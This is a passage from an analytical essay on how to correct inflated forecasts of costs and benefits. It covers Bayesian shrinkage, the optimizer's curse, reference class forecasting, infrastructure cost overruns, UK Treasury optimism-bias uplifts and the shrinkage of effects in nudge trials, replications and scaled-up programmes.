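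Many of these donors did adjust their figures. They would say that even if a charity wasted 75% of its money, a quarter of the claimed benefit would still be excellent. Karnofsky objected that they chose the size of these cuts without considering how noisy the estimate was or how far it was from normal. He argued that cuts that looked very conservative were usually far too small.

Karnofsky's example uses the shrinkage formula, which Dario Amodei worked out for GiveWell. Suppose the values of a person's actions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that an action is worth X, but the error in that estimate also has a standard deviation of X. The weight on the estimate is 1/(1 + X²), so the corrected value is X/(1 + X²). The table compares this with a flat cut of 99%.

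| Claimed value | After a 99% cut | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.000001 |

The flat cut discounts the modest claim too much and the extravagant one far too little. Karnofsky used the result against "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people unless you pay $10. A large enough number of victims makes paying look worthwhile, however small the chance that the threat is real, but with shrinkage a bigger threat deserves less attention.

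That last conclusion assumes that the error grows in proportion to the claim and that both distributions are normal. Karnofsky noted that one can apply the formula to logarithms instead, which suits estimates made by multiplication. A weight of 0.5 then turns a claim of 100 times the typical value into a best guess of 10 times, and a claim of 10,000 times into 100 times. Both cuts are severe, but the larger claim still ranks higher. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Karnofsky, agreed that donors should adjust estimates towards a prior but denied that either a normal or a log-normal distribution was right for extreme cases. He noted that even in global health, some programmes do harm and others save more money than they cost, which makes their cost-effectiveness in effect infinite. If a few options are extraordinarily good, a very high estimate is more likely to be true than a normal prior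 implies.

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* sets out the principle that someone who doubts a model should avoid probabilities very close to 0 or 1, and that giving a debatable proposition less than a one-in-a-million chance is generally a sign of extreme confidence. Advocates of AI safety could use this principle to resist a correction that cut their project's chance of averting a catastrophe to almost zero. But the principle can't set a minimum probability for every proposal. If ten million rival projects each had at least a one-in-a-million chance of being the one that averts the catastrophe, the chances would add up to more than 100%.

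These disputes don't undermine Karnofsky's view that the size of the cut should depend on the quality of the evidence. For any particular cost-effectiveness claim, the size also depends on the prior.

### Where would the prior come from?

Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, called Smith and Winkler's Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". A former GiveWell analyst responsible for its main cost-effectiveness analyses disagreed in *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. "Wrong-way reduction" is the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something nobody has. The analyst accepts that the solution may be excellent for an organisation with long records of its estimates and the measured results. Most philanthropy has no such records, and a new field has had no chance to collect them.

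Donors could use their hunches instead, but the analyst doubts that such hunches deserve to be called probabilities. To estimate the chance that scientists will emulate a whole human brain within a lifetime, the analyst thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. Using such a figure in Bayes' rule makes the answer look better founded than it is.

Karnofsky had conceded much of this. He asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, health charities, all charities or everything people do to help others, and noted that nobody had figures for any of these groups. He preferred to rely on intuition and say so. The analyst replied that this was sensible critical thinking but not a Bayesian adjustment, because anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation.

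David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, showed how much the result depends on the assumed spread in cost-effectiveness among charities. He took a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for about $100 and assumed that this was better than 95% of such charities. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, the typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the typical figure is about $4,500. Barry suggested that GiveWell's real disagreement with Giving What We Can, another group that recommended charities, was about this spread.

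Still, a rough prior can be much better than none. In the toy model, the correct weight for speculative interventions is 0.2, so an uncorrected estimate is five times too high. An evaluator who thought the real differences were twice as large as they are would use a weight of 0.5 and get an estimate two and a half times too high. An evaluator who thought they were half as large would use 0.06 and get an estimate about 70% too low. Both corrected estimates are closer to the truth than the original. Making no correction is the same as using a weight of 1, which is right only if the error is negligible compared with the real differences. Few people would defend that assumption for AI safety.

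Comparisons between causes are more sensitive to errors in the weights. With the correct weights, a speculative estimate has to be four times as high as a well-evidenced one to tie with it, but with the two mistaken weights it has to be 1.6 times or nearly 14 times as high. A rough prior can therefore be enough to show that a claim is exaggerated, but not enough to show whether the project is still the best use of the money.

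### Do real differences swamp the errors?

Some readers of the toy-model post thought the curse mattered little in practice, because causes differ so much in value that estimation errors hardly affect the choice. The formula supports this reasoning, because α is 0.99 when real differences are ten times as large as the errors.

Smith and Winkler's original paper repeated their three-option case with evenly spaced true values and found that the disappointment faded quickly, but an error in the simulation exaggerated this effect. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced the figures in *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* after a reader's query led them to the error.

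| Gap between neighbouring options (in standard deviations of error) | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, the analyst usually picks the right option but still has nearly two thirds of the original disappointment. The problem largely disappears only when the gap is two or three times the typical error.

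Causes may well differ by that much, but the evidence often consists of the same noisy estimates, and errors spread estimates out even when the true values are close together. In the toy model, the speculative estimates varied twice as widely as the well-evidenced ones, even though the true effects varied equally. A donor who saw only the estimates could easily conclude that speculative work contained both the best and the worst opportunities.

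Statisticians can separate the two kinds of spread if they know how large the errors are. Moon (2025), in *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty*, does so for government programmes with a method called empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the options' own estimates. When errors are independent of true values, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

> variance of the estimates = variance of the true values + variance of the errors

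Subtracting the variance of the errors leaves the real variation. Moon does this separately for each type of policy, since programmes for children, for example, tend to have higher returns than programmes for adults. The method also estimates the shape of the prior from the data instead of assuming it is normal, which answers part of Ord's objection. Moon proves that a government using this method makes decisions close to those it would make if it knew the true prior, even where taking the estimates at face value doesn't work well.

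Moon's method takes the size of the errors from the published studies of each policy. AI safety claims seldom come with such information, and guessing is risky when errors are large. The speculative estimates in the toy model have a standard deviation of about 224. Subtracting the variance due to the true error of 200 leaves a real spread of 100. Someone who guessed an error of 220, just 10% too high, would get a spread of only 40, and the weight on each estimate would fall from 0.2 to 0.03.

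In *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally*, Thrasymachus (2014) proposed a geometric way to calculate how far to lower an estimate towards the average, and considered it better than guessing. But any such calculation needs evidence of how closely estimates track true values.

### Several perspectives instead of one formula

Karnofsky's alternative was to stop relying on a single calculation. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds research to make space colonisation more likely. A donor using "sequence thinking" calculates the value of each and then adjusts it. The donor halves the vaccination charity's value for doubtful evidence and halves it again for doubtful competence, leaving 25%. The donor cuts the space charity's value four times, by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, leaving about one part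 in 8,000. The space charity still ranks higher because its initial estimate was far larger.

A donor using "cluster thinking" treats the calculation as one perspective among several and limits the influence of any that is very uncertain. The calculation counts only weakly in favour of the space charity, while the quality of the organisations, expert opinion and the record of similar charities all favour vaccination, so the donor chooses vaccination. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another counts for no more than an equally shaky argument that it is ten times better.

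In support, Karnofsky cites successful forecasting systems, which combine several models and don't let one uncertain model dominate. That evidence is about combining predictions rather than making decisions. Suppose nine models give a project a value of 1 and a tenth gives it a value of a million. The average is about 100,000, so a donor who averages the predictions and picks the project with the highest average will still follow the extreme model. The accuracy of weather or election forecasts doesn't justify the further step of limiting that model's influence. The limit could also lead a donor to reject a project that really is 100,000 times better. Karnofsky himself values sequence thinking for making assumptions visible and for finding important ideas that conventional opinion misses.

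Using several perspectives doesn't eliminate the optimizer's curse either. A donor who picks the project that looks good from the most perspectives will tend to pick one that looks better than it is from some of them. Several perspectives do help when their errors are independent, and the shrinkage formula shows by how much. If errors are as large as the real differences between projects, a single estimate gets a weight of 0.5, while the average of three independent estimates gets 0.75. Three estimates that all use the same probability of catastrophe would get much less, because they would share any error in it.

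New evidence about the chosen option is especially useful. In Smith and Winkler's example of three options that are each worth zero, a second, independent estimate of the chosen option would average zero, because it played no part in the choice. The outcomes of similar projects have the same advantage, because errors in the new project's plan cannot have affected them.

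## How far do large projects miss their cost and benefit forecasts?

Public construction has an unusually full record of forecasts and outcomes, though its relevance to AI safety work is a separate question. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) analysed 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. They measured cost overrun as the amount by which construction cost exceeded the forecast, adjusted for inflation and expressed as a share of the forecast. They used the forecast that decision makers had when they approved the project, because later revisions could not have influenced that decision.

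Benefit shortfall is how far benefits fell below the forecast, as a share of the forecast. Flyvbjerg and Bester counted benefits in the first year of operation, in the unit the planners had chosen, which for a railway is the number of passengers.

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Average benefit shortfall | Benefit-cost ratio too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 96% | 11% | 120% |
| Bus rapid transit | 41% | 58% | 236% |
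| Rail | 40% | 34% | 112% |
| Tunnels | 36% | 19% | 68% |
| Power plants | 36% | 6% | 45% |
| Buildings | 36% | 1% | 37% |
| Bridges | 32% | 4% | 38% |
| Roads | 24% | 4% | 29% |

Forecasters underestimated the average cost of all eight project types, but the accuracy of their benefit forecasts varied much more. Bus rapid transit (buses with their own lanes and stations) carried less than half the passengers forecast, and railways carried two-thirds. Benefit forecasts for roads, bridges and power plants were nearly right on average. The bus rapid transit figure is uncertain because it comes from only four projects, compared with 74 railways and 532 roads with usable benefit data.

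The last column follows from the other two. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost $1 billion and produce benefits worth $1.5 billion, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5. With the average errors for rail, it costs $1.4 billion and produces $0.99 billion in benefits, so the true ratio is 0.71 and the railway is a loss. A road with the same forecast and the average errors for roads would have a ratio of 1.16 and still be worth building.

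Flyvbjerg and Bester put the typical overstatement of benefit-cost ratios at 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project. Their own averages imply a wider range, with an overstatement of only 29% for roads, which make up more than half of the projects with cost data. These ratios are approximate because only 327 projects had data on both costs and benefits.

Where later figures exist, projects that attracted fewer passengers than forecast in their first year have mostly stayed behind their forecasts, even after passengers had time to change their habits. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, its trains carried 45% of the passengers forecast for the first year, and after 20 years passenger numbers still had not reached the forecast.

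Two kinds of selection affect the sample. Badly run projects often don't release their figures, which would make the true errors larger than the recorded ones. But the optimizer's curse inflates the average errors, because the sample contains only approved projects. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge this second effect but cannot measure it. Applying their averages to every proposal, including those that governments would reject, would probably overcorrect.

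### Do unexpected benefits make up for unexpected costs?

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a more hopeful account of these errors in 1967. He argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve problems. A "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties, so people begin projects they would otherwise have avoided, and then find solutions they could not have foreseen. If the two errors are about the same size, a low cost estimate does no harm and may do good.

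If Hirschman was right, when a project costs more than expected, its benefits should exceed expectations by at least as much. Bent Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested this idea against the record of real projects and rejected it as a general rule. They found that planners more often underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, as Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues recount in *Reference class forecasting*.

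Some projects that go over budget produce enough extra benefit to make up for it. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45% more than forecast but produced 90% more benefit, so its benefit-cost ratio was about 31% better than planned. According to Flyvbjerg and Bester, however, extra benefits failed to make up for extra costs in 80% of projects, and the gains from the other 20% were too small to offset those losses.

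This is strong evidence against relying on a hiding hand when approving a railway, but weaker evidence about Hirschman's idea of creative problem-solving. A count of first-year users would miss a solution that took ten years to pay off or a new use that the planners hadn't thought to measure.

### Were the projects still worth building?

Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that cost-benefit analysis of public projects is so biased that it is "worse than worthless", and that it probably leads governments to start projects that do more harm than good. Critics object that the data cannot support the second claim. The database records how far costs and benefits missed their forecasts, but not how large the benefits were compared with the costs. A project can miss its forecasts badly and still be worthwhile if its forecast benefits were high enough relative to its forecast costs.

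For example, suppose that planners expect a project to produce benefits worth 20% of its construction cost every year for 25 years, and that benefits count for 4% less with each year of delay. The forecast benefit-cost ratio is 3.1. If the eight project types are weighted equally, the average cost overrun is 43% and the average benefit shortfall is 17%. Those errors reduce the ratio to 1.8, which still makes the project a good investment. If the planners had expected annual benefits of only 10% of the construction cost, the ratio would have fallen from 1.6 to 0.9.

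The critics also point out that construction cost excludes the expense of running and maintaining the project, and that first-year passenger numbers don't measure how much each journey was worth. Flyvbjerg and Bester argue that wider benefits, such as rising property values near a station, should be roughly proportional to traffic, so a forecast that exaggerates traffic also exaggerates these benefits. That is plausible for a railway, but it is an assumption. The database is therefore good evidence that forecasts need correcting, but much weaker evidence that the projects should not have gone ahead.

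### Why averages mislead for software

Information technology (IT) projects have larger cost overruns than most construction projects, and Cantarelli and colleagues cite an average of 73%. But the overruns have a long tail. Many projects finish fairly close to budget while a few cost several times as much as planned, so the average can be far from the overrun of almost every project.

If ten software projects have equal budgets, and eight finish on budget, one costs 30% more and one costs 700% more, the average overrun is 73% but the median (the middle value) is zero. Raising every budget by 73% would give nine projects far more than they needed and still cover less than a quarter of the tenth project's cost.

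The average is also hard to estimate. A funder who had seen only the first nine projects would calculate an average overrun of about 3% and might decide that software forecasts needed no correction. Small samples often miss the extreme cases, and when a sample does include one, that case determines most of the average. In the most extreme long-tailed distributions, the average never stabilizes, however many projects one adds.

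The average still matters because it determines the total cost. If a funder has to pay for all ten projects, they cost 1.73 times the combined budget, and the funder gets 58% of the promised value per dollar even if the projects deliver all their promised benefits. A funder who relied on the median would make no correction. A funder with many projects therefore needs the average, preferably from a large sample, while a funder with one project needs to know the chance of a very large overrun.

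Construction costs have long tails too. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) treats an average overrun well above the median as a sign of a long tail. Kurtosis, a measure of the weight of extreme values, is 3 for a normal distribution. In the 2,062-project database, it is 724 for cost overruns and 6.5 for benefits. Benefits can fall only so far, since a railway cannot have fewer than zero passengers, but costs can keep rising.

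### How reference class forecasting works

Reference class forecasting uses the whole range of past outcomes to correct an estimate. A forecaster follows three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of completed projects that are similar to the new one and numerous enough to analyse.
2. List how far each project missed its forecast, and put the errors in order to show how often errors of each size occurred.
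3. Place the new project in that distribution, and raise its estimate by enough to bring the risk of an overrun down to an acceptable level.

Cantarelli and colleagues report that rail planners need to add 40% to a cost estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% to reduce the chance of an overrun to 10%. A railway initially estimated at $1 billion would therefore get a budget of $1.4 billion or $1.68 billion, depending on how much risk its sponsor accepts. The larger figure is a safer budget rather than a better prediction of the cost, so using it to calculate cost-effectiveness would usually make the project look worse than it is.

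The main difficulty is choosing the class. A broad class such as "construction" contains many projects that may have little in common with the new one, while a narrow class such as "office finishing works" is more relevant but may contain too few cases to show how often large errors occur. One study in Cantarelli and colleagues' review compared classes of different breadth on a single construction project, and found that the method outperformed the alternatives only when the past projects were sufficiently similar. The class has to be wider for projects with no predecessors. For example, engineers proposed estimating the cost of a fusion power plant, which nobody had yet built, from other projects that were similarly new and complex.

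The method can also miss new kinds of problems. Past overruns reflect earlier surprises, including some that planners could not have foreseen, but they cannot be used to estimate how much an unprecedented surprise would cost.

### The UK Treasury's uplifts

The British government has made this method routine. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, a supplement to the *Green Book*, lists standard uplifts, percentages to add to an estimate. They come from a 2002 study of past public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald.

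| Project type | Cost uplift: starting figure | Cost uplift: target after managing risks | Duration uplift: starting figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% | 25% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 200% | 10% | 54% |

Officials start with the average error that Mott MacDonald found in early business cases and reduce it as they deal with the causes of past overruns. In the Treasury's example, planners estimate that a specialist hospital will cost £100 million. The starting uplift of 51% raises this to £151 million. The planners then hire an experienced contractor, reuse a proven design, survey the site and improve the business case. Since the causes they have dealt with account for about 24% of the usual error, the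 uplift falls to 39%. Adding just under £1 million for the precautions brings the new estimate to £140 million.

These reductions reintroduce the planners' own judgement, which the method is meant to restrain. For a software project, the uplift can fall from 200% to 10%, so the result depends mainly on how well the planners claim to have managed their risks. The Treasury therefore requires clear, independently checked evidence for each reduction.

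The supplement has no standard reduction for benefits, because Mott MacDonald lacked the data to recommend one. It tells officials to calculate how far benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile, and then to consider how likely such a fall is. This test is useful when a claim depends mostly on uncertain benefits, though estimating the likelihood is still a matter of judgement.

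The current edition of the UK government's *Green Book*, from February 2026, keeps the principle but puts a public body's own record first. It tells public bodies to measure the average error in their past forecasts and to look at similar proposals elsewhere. They can use the standard uplifts if they have no such evidence. The *Green Book* also advises against routinely giving a project the extra money that the adjustment implies, because the state insures itself against such risks. Public bodies use the figure to plan their reserves instead.

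### Have forecasts made this way been more accurate?

Most tests of reference class forecasting compare what the method would have predicted for finished projects with their final costs. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) instead examines forecasts that officials made before the outcome was known. Britain made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003. The average cost overrun was 38% before the change and 5% in the 39 later large projects that Park studied.

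Park also compared Britain with the United States, which had not adopted the method. The share of British projects that finished within budget exceeded the planners' target by 12%, while the American share fell short by 17%. Better technology or construction methods are therefore less likely to explain the British improvement, since both countries had access to them.

The comparison over time is less reliable. British departments had discarded their records of the older projects, so Park took the 38% from Mott MacDonald's study and tried to collect the new data in the same way. The two sets of projects may still differ. The smaller overrun also doesn't show that projects became cheaper. If a project's final cost stayed at 138% of the old estimate, raising the estimate by 31% would by itself reduce the overrun to 5%. That is still a success for a forecasting method, because decision makers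 saw a more accurate price before they committed.

The method's two main advocates disagreed about whether it would work when planners deliberately lowballed their estimates. Flyvbjerg expected it to achieve little in those cases. Daniel Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should work there too, as long as an independent body carried out the check, because it replaces the planner's judgement with past results. Park's British results fit Kahneman's view, but Park could not observe which planners had been honest.

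Most of the 61 studies that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed were favourable to the method, with several exceptions. For 420 public buildings in Turkey, it gave the best forecasts before the design was complete, but statistical models based on the detailed design did better later. Iceland's road authority had little to gain from the method because its own forecasts were already accurate. A long-term study of a large Danish project found no improvement, which the researcher blamed on the political process that produced the estimates.

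A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that reference class forecasting would have stopped some dams that lost money but also some that turned out to be worthwhile, and would not have improved the economic results overall. A uniform uplift to cost forecasts, like any flat adjustment, could not distinguish the bad dams from the good ones.

Planners can also adapt to the method. If they know that officials will add 40% to their estimate, they can submit a lower one, and an uplift based on past errors will then be too small. Continuing to measure forecast errors, as the *Green Book* advises, should reveal this, but only after some of the new projects have finished.

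### Which estimate should count?

Several researchers reject Flyvbjerg's account of overruns, and part of the dispute is about which baseline to use. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer to measure from the construction contract price, while Flyvbjerg measures from the estimate at the time of the approval decision. That decision usually comes earlier, when the design is less complete and the estimate less accurate.

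The choice of starting estimate can greatly change the measured overrun. Andalib and Mills, in *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, describe 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally large overruns. Their costs grew by an average of about 350% during early planning and about 45% during construction. A typical project in this group would have cost more than six times its first estimate, and measuring only from the start of construction would miss most of that increase.

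Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the contract price is the right baseline for judging a builder, and the estimate at approval is the right one for judging whether decision makers were well informed. The second judgment matters more to a funder, so the relevant forecast is the one in the proposal it agreed to fund.

Most projects also overrun when costs are measured from the later baseline. In Flyvbjerg's original sample of transport projects, 86% cost more than the estimate at approval. Love's own study of 58 Australian projects measured costs from the contract price and found overruns in 95%. In the 51 projects for which researchers at the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, collected early cost data by hand, the average overrun was 52%. Critics have cited the institute's finding that most projects came in close to their announced costs, but it had no early cost data for 68%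 of its projects and assumed that none of these had overrun at that stage.

### Does bias cause overruns?

The deeper disagreement is about causes. Flyvbjerg and Bester recall a chief executive who blamed a high-speed railway's overrun on delays, unexpected geology and rising prices. They answered that the real cause was optimism, because these problems are common and the planners should have allowed for them. They think almost any such explanation describes how an overrun happened but not why the forecast missed it.

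Love and other critics attribute overruns mainly to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting. They note that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that members of large project teams may correct one another's biases, whereas the original psychological experiments studied individuals. Cantarelli and colleagues describe the evidence for optimism bias as mixed, and point to a study that found no sign of optimism in its estimates and simply inferred deliberate misrepresentation. If every overrun counts as evidence of either optimism or deception, no overrun could count against the theory that these cause overruns.

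Changes of plan are a particular problem when comparing final costs with first estimates. One Norwegian project began as an upgrade to an old ski jump and became two new jumps and a large arena. The final cost was far above the first estimate, but the public got much more than the estimate had covered. The Oslo Opera House looks more like misrepresentation. Its first estimate left out changes to the surrounding roads, which the government later made as a separate project that cost more than the opera house.

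Much of the research cannot settle the question. Of the 108 studies that Andalib and Mills reviewed in depth, 61% relied on people's opinions, usually by asking professionals to rate a list of possible causes. Such surveys show what people in the industry believe, and few professionals are likely to name their own optimism as a cause.

A forecaster can correct an estimate without knowing why earlier ones were wrong, as long as the new estimate comes from the same process. If the process has changed, the old correction may no longer fit. In Sweden, road and rail projects must pass three reviews, each with an updated cost-benefit analysis, and the estimates at the last review are typically close to the final cost. Adding the standard 40% for rail at that stage would make an accurate estimate 40% too high.

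## How much do effects shrink when a trial is repeated or scaled up?

Unlike railway planners, advocates of a social programme can often base their forecasts on a trial that has already measured the effect size, which is how much the programme changes the outcome. The best trials are randomised, meaning that researchers decide by lot who gets the programme and compare those people with the rest. Even so, the effect usually looks smaller when someone repeats the trial or expands the programme.

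### Nudges in journals and in government

Some of the most complete evidence concerns nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, without new rules or financial incentives. One example is a simpler, more personal email reminding members of the armed forces to rejoin a savings plan. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the results of every trial run since 2015 by two American "nudge units", one working with federal agencies and the other mainly with cities. They compared 126 of these trials with 26 similar ones from academic journals.

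| | Journal trials | Government trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| Participants | 505,000 | 23 million |
| Median number of people who received each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average take-up without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average increase from a nudge | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

Take-up is the share of people who do what the nudge encourages, such as getting vaccinated or paying a fine on time. On average, nudges raised take-up by about nine percentage points in the journal studies and by between one and two in the government trials.

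DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. Researchers often don't write up trials that lack a statistically significant result (one that chance alone would rarely produce), and journals often don't print them. Small samples make the problem worse. The typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, which implies that an estimate had to reach about 4.4 points to be significant. If a nudge really raises take-up by 2 points, its estimate can reach that threshold only if chance more than doubles it. In the typical government trial the threshold was about 0.6 points, so the estimate for the same nudge would almost always reach it.

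The journal trials show signs of selective publication. The strongest result was moderately above the threshold for significance in nine papers and a similar distance below it in only two. DellaVigna and Linos fitted a statistical model to the results and estimated that a trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as one with a significant result. Without this selection, the journal nudges would have averaged 3.9 points. Selective publication therefore accounts for 4.8 of the 7.3 points between the two averages, or 66%. A version of the model that also includes the type of nudge gives 77%.

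Differences between the nudges explain most of the remaining gap. The government units mostly sent letters and emails. The academics more often approached people in person, redesigned the options or tried to change environmental behaviour, and effects tended to be larger in such trials. Federal trials with academics on the team had about the same average effect as federal trials overall, so academic involvement made no obvious difference.

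The researchers also simulated how effective the government nudges would have appeared under the journals' conditions. The figures are average effects in percentage points.

| | All results available | Selective publication |
|---|---|---|
| Large samples | 1.40 | 2.43 |
| Small samples | 1.39 | 3.35 |

Small samples caused no bias on average as long as every result was available. A funder could therefore learn more about the typical effect from a complete set of small trials than from only the published trials in a set of large ones.

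The 70% figure is fairly uncertain. The 66% estimate has a standard error of 26 percentage points, and in an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) concluded that selective publication could explain the whole gap. The figure is also a share of the gap between two effects, so it can't be used directly as a multiplicative correction factor. Correcting for selective publication reduces the journal effect from 8.7 to 3.9 percentage points, a factor of 2.2, and the remaining drop to 1.4 points is a further factor of 2.8. On these central estimates, a funder who corrected only for selective publication would still expect a government nudge to have almost three times its actual effect.

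*Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2022) offers another explanation, based on 123 nudge trials and two large trials of messages encouraging COVID-19 vaccination. Effects tended to be smaller among people who were unlikely to act anyway, and when researchers measured the outcome more broadly. For example, a clinic's reminder might increase its vaccinations, but some of the extra patients might otherwise have been vaccinated at a pharmacy, so counting only the clinic's vaccinations would overstate the benefit.

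### Who predicted the smaller effect?

Before the results were public, DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and people who worked in nudge units to predict both averages.

| | Journal trials | Government trials |
|---|---|---|
| Median academic's forecast | 7.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Median practitioner's forecast | 3.3 points | 1.95 points |
| Actual average | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

For the government trials, the practitioners' predictions were about 40% too high, and the academics predicted nearly three times the actual effect. Researchers with more experience also made more accurate predictions. Those who had never run a field experiment predicted 5.0 points, and those who had run at least five predicted 3.5.

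The academics forecast the journal trials' results much more accurately than the practitioners did. However, the practitioners' forecast of 3.3 points was close to the 3.9 that DellaVigna and Linos estimate the journal nudges would have averaged without selective publication. Plausibly, the academics relied on the literature, while the practitioners had a better sense of what nudges usually achieve. They probably got it from seeing ordinary trials, including the failures, since the nudge units had never calculated an average of their own, as far as DellaVigna and Linos knew. But only 28 practitioners answered the survey, which the researchers circulated through email lists and Twitter.

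### When the first estimate was too high

An effect can shrink for two reasons. The first trial may have overestimated it, in which case the estimate needs correcting even if the new project is identical to the old one. The effect can also fall because the staff, participants or conditions change, even if the first estimate was right. The correction for this decline depends on how much the new project differs, and good management can sometimes prevent the decline.

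Replications, in which researchers test the same claim on new data, mainly reveal inflated estimates. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields including economics, education and psychology. The typical replication was large enough to have a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications, or 40% as large.

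That is a slightly larger drop than in earlier projects. Tyner and colleagues report that, across hundreds of previous attempts in the social and behavioural sciences, about half of the well-powered replications succeeded and effects averaged about half their original size. They describe the results in preclinical cancer biology as similar. A team in that field repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells, and fewer than half of the results held up, according to Zimmer (2026) in the *New York Times*.

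The choice of scale can make the shrinkage look larger. Tyner and colleagues also report an 82% drop in shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one variable that another accounts for. Shared variance is the square of the correlation, so halving the correlation cuts shared variance by three quarters. When effects are small, a treatment's benefit is roughly proportional to the correlation itself, so a funder who cut a claimed benefit by 82% because of this study would be correcting too much.

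The 40% average describes few individual findings well. In the replications, about half of the papers' findings held up, 40% showed no clear effect, and 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. As with software overruns, the average is more useful to a funder with many projects than to a funder with one.

Some of this shrinkage has causes other than errors in the original papers. The replicators chose only positive findings, so the optimizer's curse would account for some of it. A replication can also fail because it differs from the original in some way that matters. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, and it ranged from 29% to 75% across the 13 definitions that Tyner and colleagues tried.

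### When the effect itself falls

In a Kenyan trial, an education programme lost its effect when the government ran it instead of a charity. Earlier trials in several countries had found that extra teachers on short-term contracts improved learning at low cost. When Kenya's government planned to hire such teachers nationwide, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three equal groups (*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, 2018). Schools in the first group each got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, those in the second got one through the government on the same contract terms, and those in the third got none.

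The charity's teachers raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The government's teachers had no detectable effect. An inflated first estimate can't easily explain the gap, because both versions ran at the same time in randomly chosen schools and the charity's version worked. Measured differences between the two groups of teachers also explained little of it.

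The government ran the programme less well than the charity did. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, the government's teachers were present in class 63% of the time, compared with 73% for the charity's, and were paid three months late rather than two. Monitors visited 85% of the government's schools and 96% of the charity's. Of the monitoring and pay problems, only late pay was significantly associated with smaller gains in test scores.

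The size of the national programme also created opposition that a small pilot could have avoided. The government planned to hire 18,000 contract teachers, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Teachers in the government's version were less likely to believe that their contracts depended on performance, which weakened the incentive the programme relied on. Bold and colleagues are more tentative about this explanation than about the difference in test scores.

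One version of the government's programme did raise scores, by 0.53 standard deviations. It combined higher pay, central hiring and training for the school committees that oversaw the teachers. But it was the best of eight versions and was tried in only four schools, so the optimizer's curse probably inflated the result. The national programme also did not include the features that worked best. Bold and colleagues cite large deworming campaigns as a success, and they don't conclude that governments always fail at this.

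The economist John List compares the loss of effect at scale to the drop in voltage along an electrical cable. *Will It Scale?* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2024) lists five causes of this loss. The first is an inflated estimate, and the other four are real changes that happen as a programme grows.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The first result was a fluke | An early study in Honolulu found that the anti-drug programme D.A.R.E. worked, but later studies found that it did not |
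| The first participants were unusual | People who join energy-saving schemes early are keener to save energy than the general public |
| The conditions were unusual | A smart thermostat promised large savings, but most customers undid its energy-saving settings |
| Growth has side effects | Higher fares led Uber drivers to work longer, but partly by taking passengers from one another |
| Costs rise | A small trial of Chinese lessons in Saudi Arabia could employ local teachers, but a national programme might have to bring teachers from abroad |

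Rising costs can reduce cost-effectiveness even if the effect on each person stays the same, though some programmes become cheaper per person as they grow. In an interview with UChicago News, List called scaling "a weakest link problem" because any one of the five causes can spoil a programme.

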